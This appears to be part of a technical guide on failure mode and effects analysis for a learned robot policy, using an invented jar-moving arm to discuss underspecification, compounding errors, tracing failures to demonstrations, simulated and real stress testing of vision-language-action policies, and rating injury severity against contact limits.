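Training data often leave open which of several rules a policy should follow. Suppose every demonstration uses a shelf 90 cm high and a jar 12 cm tall, which the gripper holds by the rim. "Raise the base of the jar to 5 cm above the shelf" and "raise the gripper to 107 cm" then describe the same movement. An engineer trains the policy twice on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One of the resulting policies might behave according to the rule about the base, and the other according to the rule about the gripper. Both fit the demonstrations equally well and get the same score on demonstrations held back for testing.

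With a jar 18 cm tall, the first policy still works. The second raises the gripper to 107 cm, which leaves the base of the jar at 89 cm, and the jar hits the edge of the shelf.

Researchers call this underspecification. It also affects the search for misleading cues, because the same data might produce one policy that uses the tape and another that uses the shelf edge. Inspecting the data can show that a shortcut was available, but not whether a particular policy used it. Each cause entry should therefore identify the exact version of the policy's weights. After retraining, the engineer has to repeat the experiment behind the entry, even if the training data have not changed.

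### Errors that grow during a task

A policy's actions affect what it observes next. A small error can take the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound grows with the square of the task's length. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrators encountered, and the task has T steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most

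T²ε

In the worst case, the arm never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The number of wrong steps then ranges from T, if the first mistake comes at the first step, to one, if it comes at the last. Multiplying ε by the number of wrong steps for each step where the first mistake could occur and adding the results gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε.

In a 40-step task with one mistake per thousand steps (invented figures), the arm would make 0.04 mistakes per task if each mistake stayed isolated. The upper bound is 1.6, and it rises to 6.4 if the task doubles to 80 steps. A policy that recovers from its mistakes will stay near the figure for isolated mistakes.

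The bound treats each action as either right or wrong, but a robot's movements are continuous. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 20 mm and the policy moves it 20.1 mm, the action counts as wrong, and the policy will almost never match the demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. For example, a 2 mm deviation that grows by 5% per step (invented figures) reaches 14 mm after 40 steps and 99 mm after 80.

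Their proof uses two physical systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so a policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of a system the researchers designed to be difficult, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any learned policy.

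The result applies to policies whose output varies smoothly with the current state, with at most a simple kind of added noise, which excludes many current robot policies. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a movement, did better than plain behaviour cloning, and executing actions in chunks improved it further. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system settles without feedback from the policy. If it does not settle, adding noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations can help, because the recordings then show how to recover.

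Zhang and colleagues point out that a low-level controller provides this kind of stability if it pulls an arm towards a commanded position. If the jar-moving arm's policy outputs positions in chunks, the arm probably has some protection while it carries a jar through free air. The argument is weaker for the placing phase, because a jar that has started to tip over the shelf edge will not settle back.

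*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favourable result for policies that choose from a fixed set of actions. If the expert is deterministic and training uses the logarithmic objective described earlier, the guarantee does not get worse as the task gets longer. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that the guarantee does not carry over to continuous actions, because a policy cannot learn to match the expert as closely as the guarantee requires.

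Because errors grow, the analyst should go back through the recording to the first movement that differs from the demonstrations, not just to the moment of failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, studied robots stacking cubes. A robot could place a cube slightly off-centre, which counted as a success, and the tower could fall one or two cubes later. A jar that tips over on the shelf may likewise have been crooked in the gripper since it left the crate.

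### What to write in the cause column

For each cause, the worksheet can record a trigger, a weakness and an origin. The trigger is the condition in the world that causes the failure. The weakness is the feature of the policy's behaviour that makes it sensitive to that condition. The origin is the step in data collection or training that allowed the weakness to arise. The table shows these entries for the row "Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf", using invented results.

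| Entry | Text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yellow tape is 5 cm from the shelf edge instead of 10 cm | 14 failures in 20 runs, against none in 20 with the tape in its usual place |
| Weakness | The release point follows the tape, not the edge | Moving only the tape by 5 cm moved the average release point by 4.6 cm |
| Origin | All 300 demonstrations had the tape in the same place | Recordings checked; 60 new demonstrations with varied tape removed the effect |

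A different person can act on each entry. The site manager can check the tape, the test engineer can repeat the tape experiment after every retraining, and the developer can change the instructions for collecting data.

A trigger may be a combination of conditions. Suppose the gripper opens too soon in 1 of 20 runs with glare alone, 1 of 20 with a jar of unfamiliar shape alone, and 9 of 20 with both (invented figures). The entry should read "glare on a jar of unfamiliar shape", because two separate entries would make both conditions look almost harmless. A sensor fault such as a smeared lens can also be a trigger, and engineers have studied camera faults separately.

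Finding the weakness requires an intervention, in which the analyst changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the robot's movements. Simply comparing failed runs with successful ones can suggest the wrong cause. In the bookshelf test, Agia and colleagues tried a rival method called Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the white background. The background was white in every test run, so the classifier could not use it to tell failures from successes. Changing only the background would have tested its effect directly.

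Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro carried out interventions on a larger scale. They set the possible causes at random in simulation, so that no hidden circumstance could influence both a supposed cause and the result, and then used statistical tests to find which ones affected the outcome. The robot used the findings to correct its actions before they failed, which cut errors by 97% when it stacked one cube and by about 75% when it stacked three.

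The experimenter still has to choose which variables to include. Randomisation will not reveal the effect of the tape if nobody lists it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests policies under changes in camera position, lighting, background and sensor noise. These four variables are a reasonable starting list, and the worker beside the shelf can add conditions specific to the room.

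### Tracing behaviour to demonstrations

To find a weakness's origin, a developer can look through three hundred demonstrations by hand, but not through a million. The most direct automatic test would be to retrain the policy once without each demonstration and see what changes. Agia and colleagues estimate the answer without retraining:

1. They run the policy several times and label each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
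2. For each action in those runs and each step of a demonstration, they estimate how giving that step more weight in training would change the probability of the action.
3. They add up these estimates for each demonstration, multiply each by the label of its run, and average over the runs.

A demonstration gets a low score if it mainly made the actions in failed runs more likely. The estimate in the second step is called an influence function:

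influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the rate at which the training loss on the demonstration step changes with the policy's weights, and ∇f is the same rate for the log-probability of the action. H is the curvature of the total training loss, which accounts for how sharply a change in the weights would raise the loss over all the data. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

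On the bookshelf task, retraining with demonstrations chosen by these scores raised success from 11 to 21 of 25 runs (44% to 84%). In another test, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and set it down. When the team changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, the policy kept sliding it and failed every time. The scores pointed to the sliding demonstrations, which had been good for the original bin, and retraining with the selected data brought success to between 84% and 88%. Someone still had to know that the bin had changed, because the scores identified only the data behind the failing behaviour.

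These results are good evidence that the method can find harmful groups of demonstrations, but weaker evidence about any single demonstration, because the team tested the method's choices by removing or adding many at once. The scores are noisy when there are few runs. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one. The calculation assumes that the effects of demonstrations add up, and it takes about as much computing as training the policy.

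The tape example shows a more serious limit of the method. If the tape is in the same place in all three hundred demonstrations, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so none can be identified as the cause. Because the method compares demonstrations with one another, it cannot identify something that is missing from all of them.

For a VLA, the origin may also lie in the pretraining data, which the robot's owner may never have seen. Agia and colleagues showed that data selected with small policies also improved a VLA called π₀, but this result does not trace the VLA's behaviour to its own pretraining data. An analyst should treat a low score as a lead and record it as an origin only after the developer has retrained the policy without the suspected group of training data and the weakness no longer appears under the intervention.

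### Checking each stage of development

Developers can also look for causes of failure by examining each step of their development process. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, SAE International, 2025, paper 2025-01-8078) applies FMEA to the development of a machine-learning model instead of the finished model. The method comes from manufacturing, where engineers ask how each step of a process could go wrong. The table shows one failure from each of the paper's eleven stages, with an invented example for the jar-moving arm.

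| Stage | Possible failure | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Request is incomplete | Nobody asks for demonstrations with a hand in the crate |
| 2. Collect data | Data do not match the request | Demonstrators use only the nearest jars |
| 3. Ingest data | Sensor data are out of step | Wrist images lag behind the joint readings |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | A recording of a slipping jar stays in the set |
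| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts the data | Software scales the gripper opening for another gripper |
| 6. Train model | Model overfits | Policy works only with the crate in one exact position |
| 7. Tune model | Evaluation is inadequate | Developer chooses settings by their score on the training data |
| 8. Analyze model | Team relies on one metric | A high success rate hides jars that move too fast |
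| 9. Deploy model | No way to roll back | Site has deleted the previous weights |
| 10. Validate model | Test set is unrepresentative | All the test jars are 12 cm tall |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Feedback is missing | Worker catches slipping jars but nobody logs it |

A failure in this process is a cause in the robot's own worksheet, so the developer can copy it into the origin entry. The two example rows below contain invented entries and omit the usual severity, occurrence and detection ratings.

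| Column | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Collect data requests | Validate model |
| Guide word | Missing | Too little |
| Failure of the stage | Request does not ask for varied tape positions | Test covers only one jar height |
| Cause in the process | Nobody who works at the shelf reviewed the request | Developer tested only on held-back demonstrations |
| Effect on the robot | Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf | Arm carries a tall jar too low and hits the shelf edge |
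| Existing control | None | Score on held-back demonstrations |
| Action | Record 60 demonstrations with the tape moved or absent | Test three training runs with 18 cm jars |
| Owner | Data lead | Test engineer |

Row B has also produced a failure mode that was not among the arm's original six rows.

The list of stages is a useful set of prompts, but the suggested remedies vary in quality. For overfitting, Schmitt and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. If all the data show 12 cm jars, cross-validation gives both lifting rules the same score. For inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of the model's inputs, they recommend documenting the transformations, which helps someone find the mistake later but does not prevent it. Their order of stages needs changing for a robot beside a worker, because they put the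 model into use at stage 9 and validate it at stage 10.

The 2025 paper leaves a worked example of the method's benefits to future research. In the follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) add a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards, and a stage for constructing the ground truth or reward. The ground-truth stage matters for policies trained on demonstrations, where the demonstrator's movements are the ground truth. They present applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot and call the method "proven", but none of the four contributions they list compares projects that used it with projects that did not.

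### Estimating what is missing

The analyst can estimate how incomplete a list is from how often its entries recur. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of observed failures and N₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next failure is of a new mode) ≈ N₁ / N

In an invented example, the analyst has sorted the 40 failures in the arm's log into 9 modes, 4 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new mode is then 4/40, or 10%. The reasoning is that if we remove each failure from the log in turn and compare it with the other 39, its mode is new in 4 of the 40 cases, which are the failures whose modes occurred only once.

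The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. It would be 5% if two modes had been seen once, and 15% if six had. It is also a probability per failure, not per run. If the arm fails in 2% of runs (also an invented figure), the chance that the next run fails in a new way is about 0.2%. The estimate doesn't measure severity, and the missing mode could be the one that injures the worker.

The same calculation works for causes. If the analyst sorts the 40 failures by trigger and finds 15 triggers that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure has a new trigger is about 38%. A worksheet can therefore be fairly complete in its failure modes and still have large gaps in its causes.

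The figure is valid only if the next failure comes from the same mixture of circumstances as the previous 40, so the old log is a poor guide after a change of jar supplier, a different shift or a retrained policy. Clustered failures also make the figure less reliable. If 12 of the 40 happened on one sunny morning, the log contains less independent evidence than 40 separate failures would. Failures found by deliberate search don't belong in the count either, because they depend on which conditions the testers chose to search.

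Inconsistent sorting can change the result just as much. If one analyst splits the modes by jar size, the same 40 failures might form 16 modes, with 10 seen only once, and the estimate would rise to 25%. Another analyst could put every failure under "arm places jar incorrectly" and get an estimate of zero. As with the criteria for judging a run, the team should define the modes before sorting and have a second person apply the definitions.

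### Whether an incomplete column is worthless

Nobody can accept a policy's failure mode on the grounds that the team has found and removed every cause, because the next failure could easily have an unlisted one. A causes column used for this purpose gives false reassurance, and the team would do better to leave it out.

Many controls don't depend on knowing the cause. If the ordinary motor controller never lets the arm exceed 0.25 m/s, the limit holds whether glare, a tall jar or a strip of tape affected the policy. A catch tray below the shelf edge stops a falling jar whatever made the gripper open. To choose these controls, the team needs to know the failure mode and its effect, which it can describe without a full list of causes.

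Even an incomplete list of causes is useful. The team can remove the common causes, repeat the relevant experiments after retraining, and tell the site which changes require a new analysis. The list can also show that the same glare would disable two safeguards that look independent.

Each row for the policy should therefore include the entry "other causes, not identified", and the analyst should check the row's controls against that entry as well. Fixing the position of the tape does not protect against unidentified causes, so the row in which a jar falls on the worker's foot still needs the catch tray as a control.

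## Searching for failure modes in tests and simulation

So far, the rows and causes in the jar-moving arm's worksheet have come mainly from people thinking through the task. Tests can reveal failures that nobody thought of and show which predicted ones happen. The methods range from an afternoon's meeting to weeks of trials on the arm, and a team can use the quicker ones to decide what to test on the arm.

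### Brainstorming and red teaming

A brainstorming session needs a description of the task and people who know different parts of it, such as a packer who works at the shelf, the person who recorded the demonstrations and a maintenance technician. The group goes through the worksheet's phases and questions, making one list of possible failure modes and another of conditions worth varying in later tests. They will miss whatever none of them has seen. The packer knows that wet jars slip, for example, but the group may not guess that the arm's policy uses a strip of tape as a cue.

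In red teaming, one group tries to break what another has built. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, turn this into a routine. The team writes down the states the robot can be in and the actions it can take, and a program then challenges the list in three ways:

1. It combines every state with every action and every state that could follow, and the team decides which combinations are possible.
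2. It questions what each action takes for granted, both beforehand and afterwards. For "release the jar", the team would have to ask whether the jar is always over the shelf and whether it always stays upright.
3. It asks open questions, such as whether independent sources list failures for this kind of work.

The team corrects its list and starts again. In the experiments, a scripted chatbot asked the questions, and ChatGPT answered them with help from one of the researchers, who narrowed its suggestions to between two and five changes at each level. The researchers did this for eight settings, from a lunar habitat to travel planning, and gave the results to an automatic planner. The planner solved 350 of 400 tasks that included randomly chosen failures, ranging from all 50 for home repairs to 32 of 50 for a nuclear-attack scenario taken from a film.

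Sheetz and colleagues show that each level of questioning improves on the one before, but they do not compare the routine with an ordinary brainstorming session. They also ran 12 trials on two robots. The robots responded safely in ten, but in the other two the robot did not detect the hazard because the lighting changed how colours looked to its camera. The routine can help a team identify a hazard, but it cannot show that the robot will recognise it. A learned policy has no written list of states and actions, so the team can apply the routine only to its own description of the task and must treat the results as a list of things to test.

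### Varying conditions by plan

The next option is a grid, in which the team chooses conditions and values in advance and runs the policy under each. Senczyszyn and colleagues' wind tests were a small grid with one condition. The team needs a simulator or a robot, and a pass criterion for each phase. The tests produce a table of failures by condition.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale by making seven types of change to LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which several VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for ten policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

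| Type of change | Average drop in success, ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT success | π₀ success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
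| Background textures | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Some of the camera changes were small, such as a rotation of 2° to 10°. Knocking the example robot's scene camera with a crate could cause a change like this. A wrist camera helps. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without one succeeded in only 16.8% of runs after the viewpoint changed.

The small drop for reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, policies usually went for the original one, and success fell almost to zero. A grid should therefore include both changes that ought to alter the robot's behaviour and changes that ought not to. On the jar-moving arm, asking for a different jar could reveal the failure mode "arm takes a jar other than the one in the instruction".

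Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each test. Their measure of interaction reduces to a simple comparison. If s₀ is the success rate without changes, s₁ and s₂ are the rates with each change alone, and s₁₂ is the rate with both, the pair is harder than the separate results suggest when

s₁₂ < s₁ × s₂ / s₀

This held consistently for OpenVLA-OFT, so a team that tests one condition at a time will tend to overestimate how well the policy handles combinations. Testing every pair of values is still practical. For the packing room's 20 conditions, a plan needs at least 25 runs to include all 4,750 pairs. In practice it needs more, because some pairs will repeat and each scene needs several runs to catch intermittent failures.

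The team should count a run toward a phase's coverage only if the run reached that phase. If the arm drops a jar at the crate, that run has not tested how the arm places jars under those conditions.

Published grids also go out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% with changed starting poses, compared with a best score of 46.2% for changed starting poses in the 2025 benchmark. Viewpoint changes and large scene rearrangements remain difficult. The order of weaknesses in the table above is a good guide to what to test first, but each policy needs its own tests.

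Developers can also train a policy on the kinds of changes in the test grid. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with similar changes, and its success rate after viewpoint changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5°, so this result is weak evidence about other viewpoints. With changed starting poses, which the new data did not include, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The team should withhold some test conditions from the developer.

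### Learned search

Most runs in a grid may test conditions the policy handles well. A search algorithm instead uses the results so far to choose the next run. It needs a list of adjustable settings and an automatic test for failure, and it produces a collection of failing scenes. *FATE-VLA* (2026) combines a model that predicts failure with a preference for scenes unlike those already tried. On four VLAs, this combination found more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing or a search for variety alone.

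In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search over 25 simulator settings, including object positions, camera pose, light position and colours. They run the policy four times in each scene and group the scenes by the policy's internal activity at the start. The search gets a higher score for scenes that cause more failures than earlier ones in the same group, which pushes it towards unfamiliar kinds of scene.

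Zhao and colleagues want successful runs for retraining, so their method gives a failure score of zero both to scenes where all four runs fail and to scenes where none do. An analyst would have to change this rule before using the method. If the arm fails 90% of the time in some scene, all four runs will fail about 66% of the time, and the search will usually treat one of the worst scenes as harmless. For a worksheet, the team should keep scenes where every run fails and check separately that the task was possible, since failing to reach a jar that is too far away isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy.

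Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, do most of the searching without running the robot or the simulator:

1. **Collect labelled runs.** They run the robot's policy under variations they have chosen, such as different table colours, object sizes and lighting. Each run provides an image, a short text and a label, "success" or "failure".
2. **Arrange the runs by outcome.** A network turns each image and text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that acts as a position in space. Training pulls runs with the same outcome together and pushes runs with different outcomes apart. For two runs at distance d, one part of the training loss is d if the outcomes match and max(0, m − d) if they differ, where m is the separation the researchers want. Another part trains the network to predict success or failure.
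3. **Train a search policy.** A second policy learns by reinforcement learning to propose positions in this space. The program looks up the nearest labelled run and uses its outcome to calculate a reward.
4. **Read the likelihood map.** After training, the search policy favours variations that lead to failure. For a fixed list of variations, its preferences are probabilities that add up to 1. In the continuous space, the analyst can compare its preference for any two positions, including ones that correspond to variations nobody has run.

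The reward in the third step is

failure: K₁ / (p + 1) − 5n

success: −K₂ / (h × (p + 1))

K₁ and K₂ are constants, h is the length of the search, p grows with the distance from the labelled runs, and n counts how many times in a row the search policy has proposed the same variation. The search policy therefore gets the highest reward when it finds failures close to the labelled runs without proposing the same variation repeatedly.

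To test the method, Sagar and colleagues used 500 pairs of runs, each with one failure and one success, and checked whether the method ranked the failed run as more likely to fail. It was right 80.7% of the time on average over three simulated tasks. The best vision-language model, GPT-4o with five examples, scored 54.3%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. It was also given far less of the robot's record, but that can't fully explain its low score, because two small image networks trained on successes and failures also scored about 50%.

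The abstract claims that the method finds up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language models, but the published comparison with those models measures ranking accuracy, so the gain of about 26 points in ranking is better supported. Accuracy on 21 variations absent from the training data ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. This is accurate enough to help choose what to test next, but not to rule out a condition.

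The likelihood map is also easy to misread because its probabilities add up to 1 for every policy. If one policy fails only under red light and another fails under all ten kinds of light on the list, the map could show 100% for red light with the first policy and only 10% for each kind of light with the second, even though the second policy is much worse. An analyst can use the map to order the tests but should not copy its numbers into the frequency column.

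### Predicting failures from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses edited photographs rather than a realistic simulator, which could take months to build for the packing room. An image-editing model takes real images from the beginning of ordinary runs and adds a person, changes the lighting or recolours the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.

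They then feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation lies from those of ordinary training images. An image counts as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images matches the policy's known failure rate. The prediction is

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images that are anomalous

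If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of ordinary images will be above the threshold. If 90 out of 100 images edited to show a higher table are above it, the predicted success rate with that table is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm that had to grasp objects. They tested two policies under twelve changes, with at least 20 trials for each combination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success, where 1 means the same order, was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. They describe the errors as roughly what one would expect from the noise in 20 trials. But noise alone would produce an average error of about 0.1 at most, which could explain the first policy's error but not the second's.

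The method was most useful for predicting effects that people would not expect. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table's height would matter far more. The team then recorded about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and retraining raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

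The method predicts a success rate, which suggests a trigger but does not show what the arm would do wrong or how close it would come to the person. The method also misses changes that images cannot show, such as a heavier jar that looks the same. The editing model leaves shadows unchanged when it changes the light, and it edits each camera's view separately, so an added object may not match between the two. Because the method uses only the first image of each run, it cannot detect a problem that begins halfway to the shelf.

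### Trials on the real arm

Physical trials are the only option here that includes the real cameras, motors and glass. They need a robot arm, staff and a safe way to stage each condition, such as plastic jars and a padded dummy hand. They are poor at finding rare failures because a small number of trials can easily miss them, which is also why the drone's 20 successful flights were weak evidence.

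With so few trials, most should go to predicted failures with severe effects and to phases that involve contact, such as grasping and placing. Some should go to conditions where simulation or tests on edited images predicted no failure. Otherwise, the team won't learn which failures these methods missed.

### Turning a cluster of failures into a row

Suppose a search of 600 simulated runs finds 48 failures (all figures in this example are invented). The analyst watches the recordings and sorts the failures by what the arm does. In 14 of them, the arm puts a jar down correctly but hits a neighbouring jar on its way back, a failure that has no row in the worksheet.

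Next, the analyst looks for shared conditions. In 12 of the 14, the scene camera had turned by at least 4°, and in 13 there was less than 5 cm between the jars. The search favoured some conditions over others, so this is only a lead. The analyst therefore tests each condition separately, with 20 simulated runs each:

| Scene camera | Gap between jars | Runs in which the gripper hits a jar |
|---|---|---|
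| Normal | 8 cm | 0 of 20 |
| Turned 4° | 8 cm | 1 of 20 |
| Normal | 4 cm | 2 of 20 |
| Turned 4° | 4 cm | 11 of 20 |

If the two conditions acted independently, the success rate with both would be 0.95 × 0.90 / 1.00, or about 86%. The actual rate is 45%, so the combination triggers the failure. The real arm is then tested on plastic jars with both conditions and hits a neighbour in 7 of 20 runs, so the analyst can now write the row.

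| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase and question | Withdraw; wrong size (moves too far sideways) |
| Failure mode | Gripper touches a standing jar on its way back from the shelf |
| Situation that makes it dangerous | Worker's foot is below the shelf edge |
| Worst effect | Jar falls on the foot and breaks (provisional) |
| Trigger | Scene camera turned by 4° with 4 cm between jars |
| Weakness and origin | Not yet known |
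| Other causes | Not identified |
| Evidence | 11 of 20 simulated runs and 7 of 20 on the arm, with the version of the policy noted |
| Frequency | Blank |

Sorting by condition first would have given a worse result, because a group called "camera turned" might also contain jars dropped at the crate, which have a different effect and need a different control. Groups that a search program forms from the policy's internal activity have the same problem, since scenes that produce similar activity can still lead to different movements.

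### What more runs will not reveal

A search can only find failures that its settings can produce. Zhao and colleagues' 25 settings do not include a wet jar, a cracked jar or a worker's hand, so even a million runs would not reveal a failure that depends on one of these. Sagar and colleagues chose their starting variations from what they already knew about policy failures. Reading incident logs and talking to the people who work at the shelf are better ways to find new settings than running the search longer.

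The definition of failure also limits the search. These methods mostly look for tasks the robot does not complete, so they miss dangerous movements in completed runs. To catch them, the team has to program the worksheet's limits into the test, such as limits on speed near a person and on the height at which the gripper opens.

Simulators are least reliable when objects touch. They represent contact with a few numbers, such as friction and stiffness, whereas real glass may be dusty, damp or slightly out of round. A jar may therefore slip in simulation but hold on the real arm, or the reverse. The team can vary the friction over a plausible range, but it must still use the real arm to confirm any row about gripping or tipping. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones, and Majumdar and colleagues expect the difference to grow under unusual conditions.

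The share of runs that fail in a search also doesn't measure how often the robot will fail in use. If the algorithm turns the camera in 500 of its 600 runs, the result mostly reflects that choice, whereas someone in the packing room may knock the camera once a year. Benchmarks have a similar bias. For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most policies solved, which left 10,030 of 14,000 candidates, so a score of 80% does not mean that a robot will fail one time in five at work.

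### When to stop

Sheetz and colleagues let the team judge when to stop, but they also measured when new rounds of questions stopped helping. In the Mars setting, they ran ten rounds and tested the results on 200 planning tasks. Improvement levelled off at about the sixth round, when the answers began to repeat. In their main experiment, which used five rounds, the planner still failed seven of the 50 Mars tasks. They suggest that further rounds would eventually supply what was missing, but the levelling-off makes this doubtful. Repeated answers show that a team has run out of ideas, but a different team or method may still find more.

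A defensible rule therefore needs more than one quiet round. The team can stop when all of these are true:

- The planned grid is complete, including every pair of conditions for phases with severe effects.
- Two different methods have each completed a round without finding a new failure mode with a severe effect. The team fixed the size of the rounds beforehand, so that it could not stop at the first lull.
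- Someone outside the team has added conditions to the list, and the last rounds included them.
- A final batch of random scenes, drawn from the operating conditions in realistic proportions, has produced no new severe failure mode.

The last batch has to be random because the Good-Turing estimate and similar calculations don't apply to failures found by deliberate search. If new severe modes turned up in at least 1% of runs, a batch of 300 independent runs would miss them all at most about 5% of the time. This bound covers only conditions the simulator can express, and only if the simulator is realistic enough for the failure to appear. The count restarts whenever a new severe mode appears or the policy is retrained.

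The rule excludes new modes with minor effects, because an arm can put a jar down slightly wrong in endless ways. If the budget runs out before the team satisfies the rule, the worksheet should list the conditions that remain untested. The team can then narrow the operating conditions to those it has tested, for example by fitting blinds and bolting the scene camera to the wall.

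## Tracing effects to physical harm

The entries under "worst effect" in the jar-moving arm's worksheet are still provisional. To settle them, the analyst follows each failure from the wrong command to the movement it produces, then to whatever the arm or jar touches, and finally to the injury or damage.

### From a wrong command to an injury

In the row "Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf", the local effect is that the fingers release the jar. At the next level, the jar tips off the edge and falls 90 cm. The end effect depends on whether it lands on a catch tray, a bare floor or the worker's foot. The analyst can establish the gripper's movement from trials on the arm and the fall from simple mechanics, but needs injury data or a safety standard to assess the end effect.

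Suppose a full jar weighs 1 kg and the moving parts of the arm behave like a mass of 5 kg (all figures in this example are invented). At the permitted 0.25 m/s, the arm has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 0.16 joules. A dropped jar hits the floor with an energy (mgh) of 8.8 joules, more than fifty times as much. The speed limit therefore protects the worker from the arm but does almost nothing to protect them from a falling jar.

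When the arm hits someone, the peak force is a better guide to the injury than the energy. If the hand stays still and its flesh acts like a spring of stiffness k, the arm's energy all goes into compressing the spring, and the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

With a stiffness of 20 N per millimetre, the arm hits with a force of about 79 N at 0.25 m/s and 316 N at 1 m/s. Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the moving mass raises it by about 41%.

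The formula does not apply to a hand trapped between the gripper and the crate. The motors keep pushing after the arm has stopped, so the force depends on how strong they are. If they can push with 250 N, a slow arm presses on a trapped hand with more force than the 158 N from an arm that hits a hand at 0.5 m/s and knocks it aside.

### Contact limits and a severity scale

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes limits for both kinds of contact. They used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work beside people. ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes that content, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee. The trade publication The Robot Report also describes the 2025 revision as a consolidation. But ISO still describes the old specification as a complement to the new standard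 on a product page (2025), so an analyst may come across both.

The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot escape, from transient contact, in which it pushes the body part away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. The limits differ between parts of the body, so the analyst has to look up those for a hand or a face and test the finished arm against them. The same limits apply whether a person or a training algorithm produced the robot's program. They help little with broken glass, which can cut at very low force.

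IBF Solutions also lists a reduced-speed function with a ceiling of 250 mm/s, the same as the example robot's invented limit. Staying within that speed does not guarantee that the arm meets the contact limits, as the trapped hand illustrates. The European version has been a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, so a robot built to it is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements that the standard covers.

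The example worksheet can keep the four categories of the 1980 military standard. The examples are invented.

| Severity | Harm to people | Example on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death | Arm drives a broken jar into the worker's neck |
| Critical | Severe injury, such as a fracture, an amputation or a deep cut | Full jar falls on an unprotected foot |
| Marginal | Minor injury, such as a bruise or a shallow cut | Padded part of the arm pushes a forearm aside |
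| Minor | None | Jar stands 2 cm out of place |

The same movement can belong in different categories. If nobody can get within reach, a fast swing breaks only jars, and a dropped jar is unlikely to break a toe if it is plastic and empty. The analyst should therefore record the speed, the load and the person's position beside the rating, and rate the row again when any of them changes.

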